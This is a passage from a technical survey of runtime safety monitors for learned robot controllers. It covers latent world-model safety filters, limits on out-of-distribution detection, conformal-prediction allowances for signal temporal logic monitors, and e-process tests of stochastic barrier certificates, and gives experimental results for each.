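A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict the results of a robot's actions. Its encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. Its dynamics network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. People label failures in the recordings, such as a fallen tower. A failure classifier ℓ trained on these labels gives a positive number for latent states that look safe and a negative number for failures.

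*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes a safe region from these parts. The value of a latent state is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

which is the lowest safety margin the robot would reach if it took the best action at every step. A negative value means that, according to the model, no action can prevent a failure. A latent safety filter lets the robot's policy act as long as the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold δ. Otherwise a backup policy takes the action with the highest value.

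The arrangement resembles Simplex, but both the region and the backup are learned. V comes from reinforcement learning on runs that the world model generates, so neither a proof nor a sample of real runs supports the region.

### How a dangerous action can look safe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training recordings never show the car inside the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens when the car drives into the rectangle, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place outside it. The classifier finds no failure in these images, so the filter lets the car drive on.

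*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the word "hallucination" for such outputs, which look plausible but no longer match reality. Training makes them likely because the dynamics network has only learned to produce latent states like those in the recordings, so it may produce a familiar state even for an unfamiliar action. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that predicted runs in four simulated tasks drifted from unfamiliar starting states back towards familiar ones, even where the real system would have behaved differently.

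Checking whether the predicted state resembles the training data is therefore of little use to a monitor. In one of Seo and colleagues' car tests, a filter that relied on such a check accepted 44 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

### Adding unfamiliar transitions to the failure set

Their own filter, UNISafe, checks the current latent state together with the proposed action. They build it as follows:

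1. Train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. All learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, and each outputs a mean and a variance.
2. For any state and action, measure how much the predictions disagree. Call the result u.
3. Choose a threshold ε for u from recordings held out of training.
4. Replace the safety margin ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative for a known failure and also whenever the disagreement exceeds ε.
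5. Compute V again with the new margin. The safe region loses every state from which the robot can avoid neither a known failure nor an unfamiliar transition.
6. During operation, hand control to the backup policy if the proposed action has a disagreement above ε or the value of the next state is δ or less.

The disagreement is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes the random variation that every network expects anyway. Suppose two networks predict means that are 1 unit apart. If each expects random variation with a standard deviation of 1, their predictions largely overlap and u is 0.12. If each expects only 0.25, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

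For most tasks, Seo and colleagues set ε so that at most 5 per cent of ordinary runs should have more than 5 per cent of their steps above ε. This limits false alarms on transitions that resemble the recordings. It does not limit missed detections, because the held-out recordings contain no unfamiliar transitions.

### Tests on a car, a stack of blocks and a tower

A second car test used recordings of 1,000 careful drives around an obstacle and 50 random ones. An ordinary latent filter, which ignored uncertainty, accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe accepted 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing at the obstacle, the ordinary filter's backup policy failed in 37 per cent of runs and UNISafe's in 18 per cent. Over all of the roughly 10,000 safe starts, however, the ordinary filter's policy failed in 2 per cent of runs and UNISafe's in 3 per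 cent. UNISafe's advantage also disappeared when the recordings included 500 or more random drives, because these contained enough failures for the ordinary filter to learn from.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that ran out of time:

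| Version and policy | No filter | Filter ignoring uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, reinforcement learning | 41 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 20 / 8 |
| Normal, imitation of safe runs | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| Hard, reinforcement learning | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Hard, imitation of safe runs | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes in every row. The ordinary filter made both imitation policies fail more often than they did alone, perhaps because its backup chose actions that were less safe than estimated. UNISafe's caution left many more runs unfinished. In the first row, it overrode 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter. Measuring disagreement without subtracting the expected variation reduced failures slightly further, to 18 per cent, but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

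In the physical test, a robot arm played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed again in 82 per cent of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8 per cent with UNISafe. This is the study's strongest result, but every replayed sequence was dangerous, so it measures only missed detections and not how often UNISafe interrupts a harmless sequence.

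### Keeping the system where the data were dense

Two earlier methods also keep a robot close to its training data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, start from the density P(s, a) of each state and action in the data. A rule that only requires P to stay above a threshold c at each step can lead the robot into a dead end, where every remaining action is unfamiliar. They therefore compute

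G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t),

which identifies the least familiar moment that the robot cannot avoid even with the best later actions. If G is at most −log c, the robot can keep the density at c or above forever. The guarantee requires an exact G, and a learned one has errors. In tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, and a strict one made it stand still. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a learned model can be wrong where data are dense.

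Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier B in latent space from safe demonstrations alone. Leaving out the weights, the training minimises

Σ[ε₁ − B(x)]₊ + Σ[ε₂ + B(x̃)]₊ + Σ[ε₃ − (Ḃ(x, u) + γ(B(x)))]₊,

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, x and u are demonstrated states and actions, Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, γ is an increasing function, and the ε's are small positive margins. The three sums penalise violations of the three barrier conditions from the satellite study. The "unsafe" states x̃ are artificial. The program picks actions that the demonstrators would have been unlikely to take, predicts one step ahead, and labels the result unsafe. If nobody in the demonstrations ever stopped on an empty stretch of road, stopping there could count as unsafe.

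### Unfamiliar but harmless

In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) make this assumption explicit by defining unfamiliar states as unsafe. They trained a policy to play the video game Breakout on a black background. They also trained a second network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training images, and used its copying error to measure unfamiliarity. At first the error responded only to severe changes. Passing the random network's output through a sine function made the output harder to copy and the error more sensitive. The monitor then switched the policy off after 50 steps when the background had a grey value of 15, which is almost black on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

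The alarm correctly indicated that the images no longer resembled the training images. Whether the policy could still play has to be judged from its score on the grey background, which the switching rule does not use.

UNISafe needed an exception for unfamiliar states that were harmless. In the obstacle test, the car could safely leave the recorded area after passing the obstacle, so Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty there using the car's true position, which a robot with only a camera would not know. The Jenga filter worked better with a new block colour, since the disagreement stayed below ε and the robot carried on. Larger visual changes made even the backup's actions uncertain, and the robot halted.

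False alarms were a serious problem on a more complex task. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the time step or delayed the images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared. But it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the backup kept taking over, and the arm often stalled.

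### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A detector that learns only from familiar inputs also faces theoretical limits on how well it can detect unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends a 2022 analysis by Fang and colleagues. In the 2024 paper, detection is learnable if, with enough data, the learner approaches the lowest error possible for its class of detectors, whatever unfamiliar inputs occur later and however common they are.

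One of its results concerns detectors that sort a finite number of possible inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. It assumes that no input belongs to both groups and that the class of available detectors includes the one that accepts every input. Detection is then learnable if and only if the class contains a detector for every possible way of sorting the inputs, except perhaps the one that rejects them all.

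An example shows why a limited class of detectors fails. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, where 1 and 3 are familiar and equally common, 2 is unfamiliar, and a detector can accept only an unbroken range. If 2 is rare in use, the best detector accepts all three. If 2 makes up nine-tenths of the inputs, accepting only 1 is better. The training data are the same in both cases, so no learner can choose correctly in both.

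No practical network meets the condition, because it can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible detectors. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^32,000,000 detectors. But there are 2^80 possible ten-pixel grey images with 256 shades, and 2^(2^80) ways to sort them into two groups. Engineers therefore cannot expect a detector to be close to the best for every conceivable shift.

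The result covers the worst case, so detectors may still work on the shifts a particular robot meets. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker definition that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. But engineers may then not know in advance whether they have enough data. Both papers also concern detecting unfamiliar states rather than dangerous ones, so even a perfect detector would accept a dangerous state that looks familiar.

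### Familiar but dangerous

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) produced such states on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. With only a colour camera, the latent filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time. Hot wax can look much like cooler wax in a colour image, so a detector of unfamiliar images can miss the overheating.

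In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only a colour camera gave a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, the model gave such a low probability for only one movement that caused a spill.

The encoder can also discard information that the camera does record. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure the effect by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to stop the dangerous one. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that fall in such mixed cells, and they prove that it is the smallest share this kind of filter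 can refuse while accepting no recorded dangerous transitions. In a simulated navigation task, training a separate encoder on the safety labels gave a lower overlap and fewer refusals than adding a classifier to the world model or including the labels in the world model's own training.

Random outcomes are a different problem, which UNISafe does not address because it subtracts expected variation. When a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, the same movement may succeed or flip the egg, depending on how much oil is underneath. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train the filter against the worst next state that is still plausible given the recordings. This cut failures from 11 to 4 per cent for a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed, and from 44 to 13 per cent on a real robot arm. The method deliberately excludes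 states unlike the recordings, so it complements a check for unfamiliar transitions but cannot replace one.

Like the five versions of TaxiNet, the models in UNISafe's ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Berger and colleagues followed predicted runs for 50 steps from unfamiliar starts. The disagreement soon fell to the level of familiar runs, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. UNISafe is partly protected because V depends on the lowest margin in a run, so a single step above ε is enough to mark the run as unsafe. If no step exceeds ε, UNISafe doesn't detect the accumulated error.

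A change in dynamics can have the same result. Cao and Bansal simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and the car crashed into an obstacle. UNISafe calculates disagreement from the current latent state and the proposed action, but the patch changed only the outcome of that action.

Cao and Bansal's own filter therefore measures the prediction error at each step, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the new camera images. After large errors, the filter searches a wider neighbourhood of the next predicted state and uses the lowest V it finds there. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply and the backup steered the car away in time.

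They also tested the filter on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The comparison can reveal a problem only after at least one bad prediction, which may be too late if the first error causes the failure. It also may not help with the hot wax, because predicted and observed colour images can match while the temperature rises.

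## Safety margins recalibrated when the data change

Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious after a badly wrong prediction, but engineers have to decide how much caution to add for an error of a given size. Conformal prediction calculates that amount from recorded errors. A monitor that uses it predicts the coming trajectory, calculates the margin by which that trajectory would satisfy the safety rule, and subtracts an allowance for prediction error. It raises an alarm if no margin is left.

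### An allowance from recorded errors

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions that have to hold over time. STL also gives each trajectory a safety margin, which is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule. If an aircraft must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, the margin is its lowest altitude in that time minus 750 m.

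Let ρ̂ be the predicted margin and ρ the true one. The error ρ̂ − ρ is positive when the prediction was too optimistic. Engineers record this error in n calibration runs that they did not use to train the predictor. They then set the allowance C to the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the permitted share of overruns, meaning errors larger than C. For 99 runs and α = 5 per cent, C is the 95th smallest error. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives a rank that does not exist, so the allowance is infinite and the monitor always raises an alarm.

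The rule assumes that the runs, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable. If the assumption holds, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it is within the allowance if it takes one of the lowest 95. This is true however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor gets a larger allowance.

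Lindemann and colleagues tested a simulated F-16, using 5,680 calibration runs and a 95 per cent target. Of 100 test errors, 96 were within the allowance, and no run that passed the check broke the altitude rule. They also tested two controllers that steer a simulated car round a long bend, and for each, 95 of 100 errors were within the allowance. One run under the first controller, which had learned by imitation, passed the check but broke the lane-keeping rule. The second controller had no such run.

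The monitor can miss a rule violation only when there is an overrun, so it misses violations in at most 5 per cent of all runs. But if only 2 per cent of runs are unsafe, the monitor could miss every one of them and still meet this guarantee.

A second version of the method bounds the error of each predicted state, so engineers can see when the system may break the rule and which part of the rule it may break. But this version divides α equally among the steps. For 200 steps and α = 5 per cent, each step gets 0.025 per cent, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

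### A larger allowance for a limited shift

Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, so the allowance is about 0.95 m. If a wet road adds 0.3 m to every error, the share of errors that exceed the allowance rises from 5 to 35 per cent. The runs are no longer exchangeable, because the new error is more likely to rank high than low. Under the bound used for the quadrotor's start region, the overrun rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two error distributions. That distance is 0.3 here, which equals the actual rise of 30 percentage points.

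Robust conformal prediction makes the allowance large enough for every distribution within a stated distance ε of the calibration data. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, used it to extend Lindemann and colleagues' monitors. For total variation distance, their formula reduces to taking the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉-th smallest error.

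With 99 runs, α = 5 per cent and ε = 3 per cent, this is the 98th. The number of runs needed grows without limit as ε approaches α. ε must stay below α, as in Hashemi and colleagues' method, which rules out the wet road, where ε is 30 per cent.

The first test added random noise to one altitude path from an F-16 simulator. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The estimated ε was 0.142, and the target was to keep 80 per cent of errors within the allowance. With 2,000 calibration runs, the correction moves the allowance from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust allowance reached the target.

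In the second test, a simulated Franka robot arm had to pick up a small box, show it to a human inspector without moving it too fast near them, and put it down. The researchers shifted the range of starting positions by 1 cm along each horizontal axis. With 1,500 calibration runs and the same 80 per cent target, they estimated ε at 0.051 for the errors in the safety margin. Because this is above 0.05, a 95 per cent target would have been impossible even for such a small shift. For the version that bounds individual parts of the rule, ε was 0.076, and coverage exceeded 80 per cent even without the correction because that version was already cautious.

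To estimate ε, Zhao and colleagues compared 800 runs from each set of conditions. An operator who had 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly. The researchers suggest that engineers would in practice treat ε as a tuning parameter, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurately the engineers guessed its value.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to rules about space as well as time. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case margin triggers a safety override.

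Engineers can instead reweight the calibration data if they can estimate the ratio of each situation's new frequency to its old one. An error from a situation that is now twice as common then counts double. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates these ratios using a small set of deployment data. Inaccurate estimates weaken the guarantee.

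### An allowance that changes at every step

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The method replaces the fixed α in the allowance rule with a level α_t, which it updates after each step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after an overrun and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, an overrun lowers α_t by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the allowance. Each step without an overrun raises α_t by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 such steps offset one overrun.

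The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

average overrun rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (Tγ).

The level can't drift far. Below 0, the allowance is infinite, so no overrun can occur and the level rises again. Above 1, every step counts as an overrun and the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the average overrun rate differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

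For γ = 0.01, α_1 = 5 per cent and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.96/10, so the rate can be at most 9.6 points off target. Most of that range is harmless because the monitor is too cautious there. The average overrun rate can exceed its target only if α_t falls. Since α_t can fall by at most 6 points, the average rate is at most 5.6 per cent over 1,000 steps and 11 per cent over 100.

This guarantee requires no assumption about the data, but it covers only the average overrun rate. Suppose a car drives along an easy straight for 900 steps without an overrun. The level rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and the allowance shrinks to the median calibration error. If the car then reaches a sharp corner, 53 overruns can occur in a row before the allowance becomes infinite. At ten steps a second, the monitor would be unreliable for over five seconds in the corner, where the danger is greatest, yet the average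 overrun rate over all 953 steps would be only 5.6 per cent.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds for shorter periods, provided the overrun rate changes smoothly with the level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past errors so the allowance adapts sooner, but its guarantee still holds only as a long-run average. A guarantee that holds at every moment of a run requires a different kind of test.

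### Learning to predict under the new conditions

A growing allowance keeps the overrun rate down but causes more false alarms. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also improves the predictor. The monitor saves the recent states whenever a prediction error exceeds a threshold. A clustering program later groups the saved sequences, and a new predictor is trained on each group. During operation, the monitor uses whichever predictor's training data best match the last few states. The old predictors remain available, so the monitor can still predict ordinary driving.

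They tested it on two simulated cars with neural policies. The first was the small racing car that Ivanov and colleagues had verified, now driving round a square corridor with missing or noisy LiDAR rays. The second drove on a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, compared with one in training. Both monitors predicted collisions up to five steps ahead, with α = 10 per cent. Each cell in the table gives recall (the share of violations that the monitor predicted), then precision (the share of alarms that were correct), in per cent.

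| Method | Five LiDAR rays missing | LiDAR noise of up to 1 m | Up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an allowance | 48 / 100 | 79 / 97 | 82 / 71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 56 / 85 | 90 / 79 | 90 / 67 |
| Robust conformal | 45 / 87 | 63 / 87 | 77 / 71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 56 / 92 | 96 / 61 | 97 / 54 |
| Adaptive, with new predictors | 94 / 76 | 98 / 79 | 98 / 59 |

With five rays missing, the adaptive allowance failed to catch 44 per cent of the violations, although its overrun rate stayed within the theoretical bounds. Most steps are far from a collision, so accurate predictions there can offset bad ones near the walls in that rate. Lin and colleagues report that their results dropped suddenly where the car reached difficult places such as sharp corners. The allowance also reacts late, because the monitor can't check a prediction until five steps later.

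The new predictors raised recall to 94 per cent and the average warning time from 3.1 to 4.8 steps, out of a possible five. They were trained on runs with the same fault, including some that ended in a crash, so results for a car with the fault for the first time would be closer to the 56 per cent. Even with the new predictors, four in ten alarms on the two-lane track were false.

The robust method had no valid guarantee in these tests because the estimated shift was larger than α in every shifted setting. The monitor also received exact data on the car's position and all obstacles, so the LiDAR faults corrupted the policy's input but not the monitor's. In a car whose only sensor is the LiDAR, they would corrupt both.

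### Moving inputs back towards the training data

After an alarm, the system still needs a way to respond. Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that engineers should try to restore reliable inputs instead of switching the network off whenever the data change. Their example is the method in *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which corrects a batch of images before a neural network classifies them, using operations such as removing noise or adjusting contrast. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses each correction based on the images' average brightness, contrast and entropy. The program stops when the measured distance between the corrected batch and a clean one has fallen far enough or is no longer falling by much.

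The tests used photographs with artificial faults. A standard classifier was 74.5 per cent accurate on the unaltered photographs. One kind of noise reduced its accuracy to 28.6 per cent, and the corrections raised it to 42.8 per cent, the largest gain in the study. The gains were mostly smaller for classifiers already trained to cope with faults. On photographs with simulated snow, the corrections lowered accuracy by one to two points. On a second set of images, they lowered one classifier's accuracy by 3.6 points because a preliminary check had wrongly marked the images as suitable for correction.

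These studies did not test the method on a policy in a closed loop, where it would need to be faster. The corrections are designed to preserve what an image shows, such as a dog or a lorry, but a steering policy also needs exact positions, and removing noise could blur the edge of a taxiway line. If the correction moves an image into a certified input region, the membership test passes, but the certificate applies to the corrected image. The policy's action may still be wrong for the real scene if the correction removed or altered something important.

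### When updating the policy causes the shift

A new policy visits different states, so errors recorded under the old one may no longer be representative. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, study this problem for controllers that use a barrier or Lyapunov function with an imperfect model. For a barrier function h that is zero or more in the safe region, the controller makes the smallest change to the desired command that satisfies

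∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + k·h(x) ≥ r‖∇h(x)‖,

where f̂ is the model, k is a positive constant and r is a margin for the model's error. If the error stays below r throughout a run that starts in the safe region, the system remains there. It seems natural to record the largest model error in each calibration run and set r by conformal prediction. But r affects the controller, the controller affects which states the system visits, and the model's error depends on those states.

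They give an example in which the margin, meant to add caution, makes a safe system fail in every run. A quantity x must stay at zero or above. The model assumes that x changes at the rate u, but it really changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers it. The calibration policy always commands −0.3, which raises x and keeps every run safe. For two-second runs and α = 10 per cent, conformal prediction sets r to about 1.34. With k = 0.5, the controller then requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. That is positive for every start between 0 and 1, so x falls below zero in every run.

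Their remedy is to update the controller in rounds. In each round, engineers collect runs under the current controller and calculate a conformal threshold q for the model error. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + M,

where M limits how much the largest model error in a run can grow when the new controller replaces the old one from the same start. To calculate M, they assume that the real system, the model and the controller are Lipschitz continuous. This means that a small change in the state or command changes their output by at most a fixed multiple. A small change to the controller can then move the trajectory, and with it the model error, only by a limited amount.

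If the old and new controllers differ only in their margins, M can be written as κ|r′ − r|, where κ is a constant. For r = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) ≈ 1.62.

The extra 0.12 above q covers the change of controller. If κ is below one third and there is enough calibration data, successive margins settle close to a fixed value.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because the constant grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the distance between two neighbouring trajectories can grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, it can increase 148-fold in five seconds and more than 160,000-fold in twelve. Engineers also need a limit on how sharply the real system responds, even though they don't know its equations. They can estimate the constant from data, but with less confidence. For a retrained neural policy, they would need to bound the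 difference between the old and new commands throughout the region that the runs may visit.

One test of the method used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with κ = 0.3 and a target of 90 per cent. Calibrating once, before the first update, covered the model error in only 66.8 per cent of runs. Recalibrating each time without M covered it in 87.2 per cent, and the full method in 99.8 per cent. All three kept the robot safe in every run, so the experiment supports the guarantee on the model error but does not show that the full method prevents collisions. On a simulated pendulum, calibrating once also worked well, while a controller with no margin failed to stabilise it.

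M covers only the shift that the new controller causes. If the floor becomes slippery between two rounds, the recorded errors still come from the dry floor, and the next margin may be too small.

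## Testing a barrier against the observed motion of a robot arm

Adaptive conformal prediction controls a monitor's error rate only on average over a long run, so it helps little when a robot's task lasts only 15 seconds. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues test a learned barrier in a way that limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however often the monitor checks. The test uses only the robot's observed motion, so it needs no model of the robot.

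### A barrier that must not rise on average

The satellite's barrier limits how B may change on every run. With random disturbances, such as gusts or slipping wheels, an unlucky step can move almost any state towards danger, so few barriers could meet such a condition. A stochastic barrier limits the average change instead. In the version that Cao, Wu and colleagues use, low values are safe, and

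1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state, and
3. E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) at every safe state x,

where E is the average over the random disturbances.

If these conditions hold, the probability that a run stays safe forever is at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the start state. For example, if many runs start from a state where B = 0.05, and we freeze each run at the moment it becomes unsafe, condition 3 keeps the average of B across all runs at or below 0.05. B is at least 1 for every frozen run and never negative for the others, so at most 5 per cent of runs can become unsafe.

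One of the benchmarks has a single state variable, which must stay between −1 and 1:

x(k+1) = (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(k) · (1 − x(k)²),

where ξ is a random number between −1 and 1. The barrier is B = x². Since the average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is exactly 1, the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never above x². From x = 0.4, where B is 0.16, the barrier guarantees that at least 84 per cent of runs stay safe. In fact all of them do, because x can never get beyond 0.77.

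B can still jump in a single step. If x is 0.1 and ξ is 1, the next state is 0.198, and B rises from 0.010 to 0.039. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever B rises, as the CertPM monitor by Yu and colleagues does, would constantly interrupt this system even though its barrier is valid. A useful monitor has to estimate from a single run whether B rises on average.

### From rises to evidence

The monitor keeps a score M, which starts at 1. At each step it does the following:

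1. Choose a number λ ≥ 0 from the observations so far.
2. Observe the next state and compute the increment δ = B(new state) − B(old state).
3. Multiply M by 1 + λδ.
4. Raise an alarm if M has reached 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

With λ = 5, M is multiplied by 1.10 when B rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and by 0.85 when B falls from 0.12 to 0.09.

M behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on B rising. If condition 3 holds, the expected increment is zero or less, so the expected factor is at most 1. No choice of λ can then make the gambler richer on average. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, gives the consequence:

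Pr(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5 per cent, the alarm threshold is 20. Suppose the gambler stops playing when they reach 20 euros. Their expected wealth is still at most 1 euro, so the probability that they reach 20 euros is at most 1 in 20.

This limit covers all steps of the run together, so unlike the quadrotor's certificate, it needs no correction for repeated checks. Statisticians call a score like M an e-process, which means it is never negative and, if the tested hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1 no matter when one decides to stop.

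The argument requires M to stay nonnegative. Since B can't fall below zero, δ is never less than −B(x), so keeping λ at or below 1/B(x) is enough to ensure this.

### Choosing the bet

Any λ within this cap preserves the false-alarm limit, but the choice affects how quickly evidence builds up. The simplest choice is the maximum, λ = 1/B(x), at every step. Each factor is then the new value of B divided by the old one, and the product of the factors is the current value of B divided by its starting value. For α = 5 per cent, the alarm would sound when B reaches 20 times its starting value. In the example with B = x², if B starts at 0.16, it would have to reach 3.2. B is below 1 at every safe state, so the alarm could not sound while the state was still safe.

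Cao, Wu and colleagues adapt the bet to recent increments. After each step, the monitor updates two sums,

S ← 0.92·S + δ and Q ← 0.92·Q + δ²,

and bets λ = S/Q, but never less than zero or more than the smaller of 100 and 1/B(x). The ratio is large when B has been rising steadily and small when it has been fluctuating. If B has mostly been falling, S is negative and the bet is zero, so M keeps its value until B starts to rise again. The factor 0.92 halves the weight of an increment after about eight steps. Without it, S would equal the total change in B since the start, and an early fall would hide a later rise.

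The cap also limits how fast evidence can accumulate, whatever the bet. While B only rises, each factor is at most the new value of B divided by the old one, so M can't exceed the ratio of B's current value to its starting value. A tenfold score then requires at least a tenfold rise in B. M can exceed this ratio only if B sometimes falls and the monitor doesn't bet on those steps.

### Harder or easier early alarms

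Robot runs usually have a time limit of K steps, and engineers may prefer alarms earlier or later within it. A patience parameter a changes the threshold at step t to

a^(K−t)/α.

If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α at the end, which suppresses alarms from brief disturbances such as a drone's wobble after take-off. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is then at most α. If a is below 1, the threshold starts low, and the limit on that chance rises to α/a^(K−1).

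For α = 5 per cent and K = 400, the threshold in the experiments' patient setting starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20. In the early setting it starts at 7.4 and rises to 20, and the false-alarm limit is 13.6 per cent. Cao, Wu and colleagues prove that if a threshold fixed in advance drops below 1/α at any step, some evidence process that satisfies the hypothesis will cross it with a probability above α. One such process stays at 1 until that step and then jumps either to the threshold or to zero.

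### False alarms across many runs

The monitor resets M to 1 at the start of each run, so α limits the chance of a false alarm in a single run. Engineers can keep the chance across all runs within α by dividing α by the number of runs, as with the quadrotor's repeated checks. For α = 5 per cent and 100 runs, this raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. If each step multiplied M by 1.05, an alarm would then take 156 steps instead of 62.

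If nobody knows how many runs there will be, engineers can halve α with every run, but the threshold in the 20th run would then be about 21 million. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* uses a slower schedule for its repeated tests, in which the r-th test gets a share of the total proportional to

1/((r + 1) · ln²(r + 1)).

These shares also add up to a finite total, and the threshold for the 20th test is only about 8,200. Cao, Wu and colleagues control false alarms for each run separately in all their experiments.

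### Valid and invalid barriers

The benchmarks used 1,000 start states, with 1,000 simulated runs from each. With the valid barrier B = x², the highest alarm rate from any start state was 0.9 per cent for the standard threshold (limit 5 per cent), 0.1 per cent for the patient threshold (limit 5 per cent) and 3.5 per cent for the early threshold (limit 13.6 per cent). A second valid barrier, for an oscillator with two state variables, caused no alarms.

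The researchers then invalidated the second barrier by adding a disturbance that always pushed the oscillator in the same direction from step 100 onwards. At one state, B was expected to rise from 0.1986 to 0.2032 in the next step. With the patient setting, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, but none became unsafe. The alarms were therefore false as predictions of danger, although they correctly indicated that the barrier no longer supported any claim about the system.

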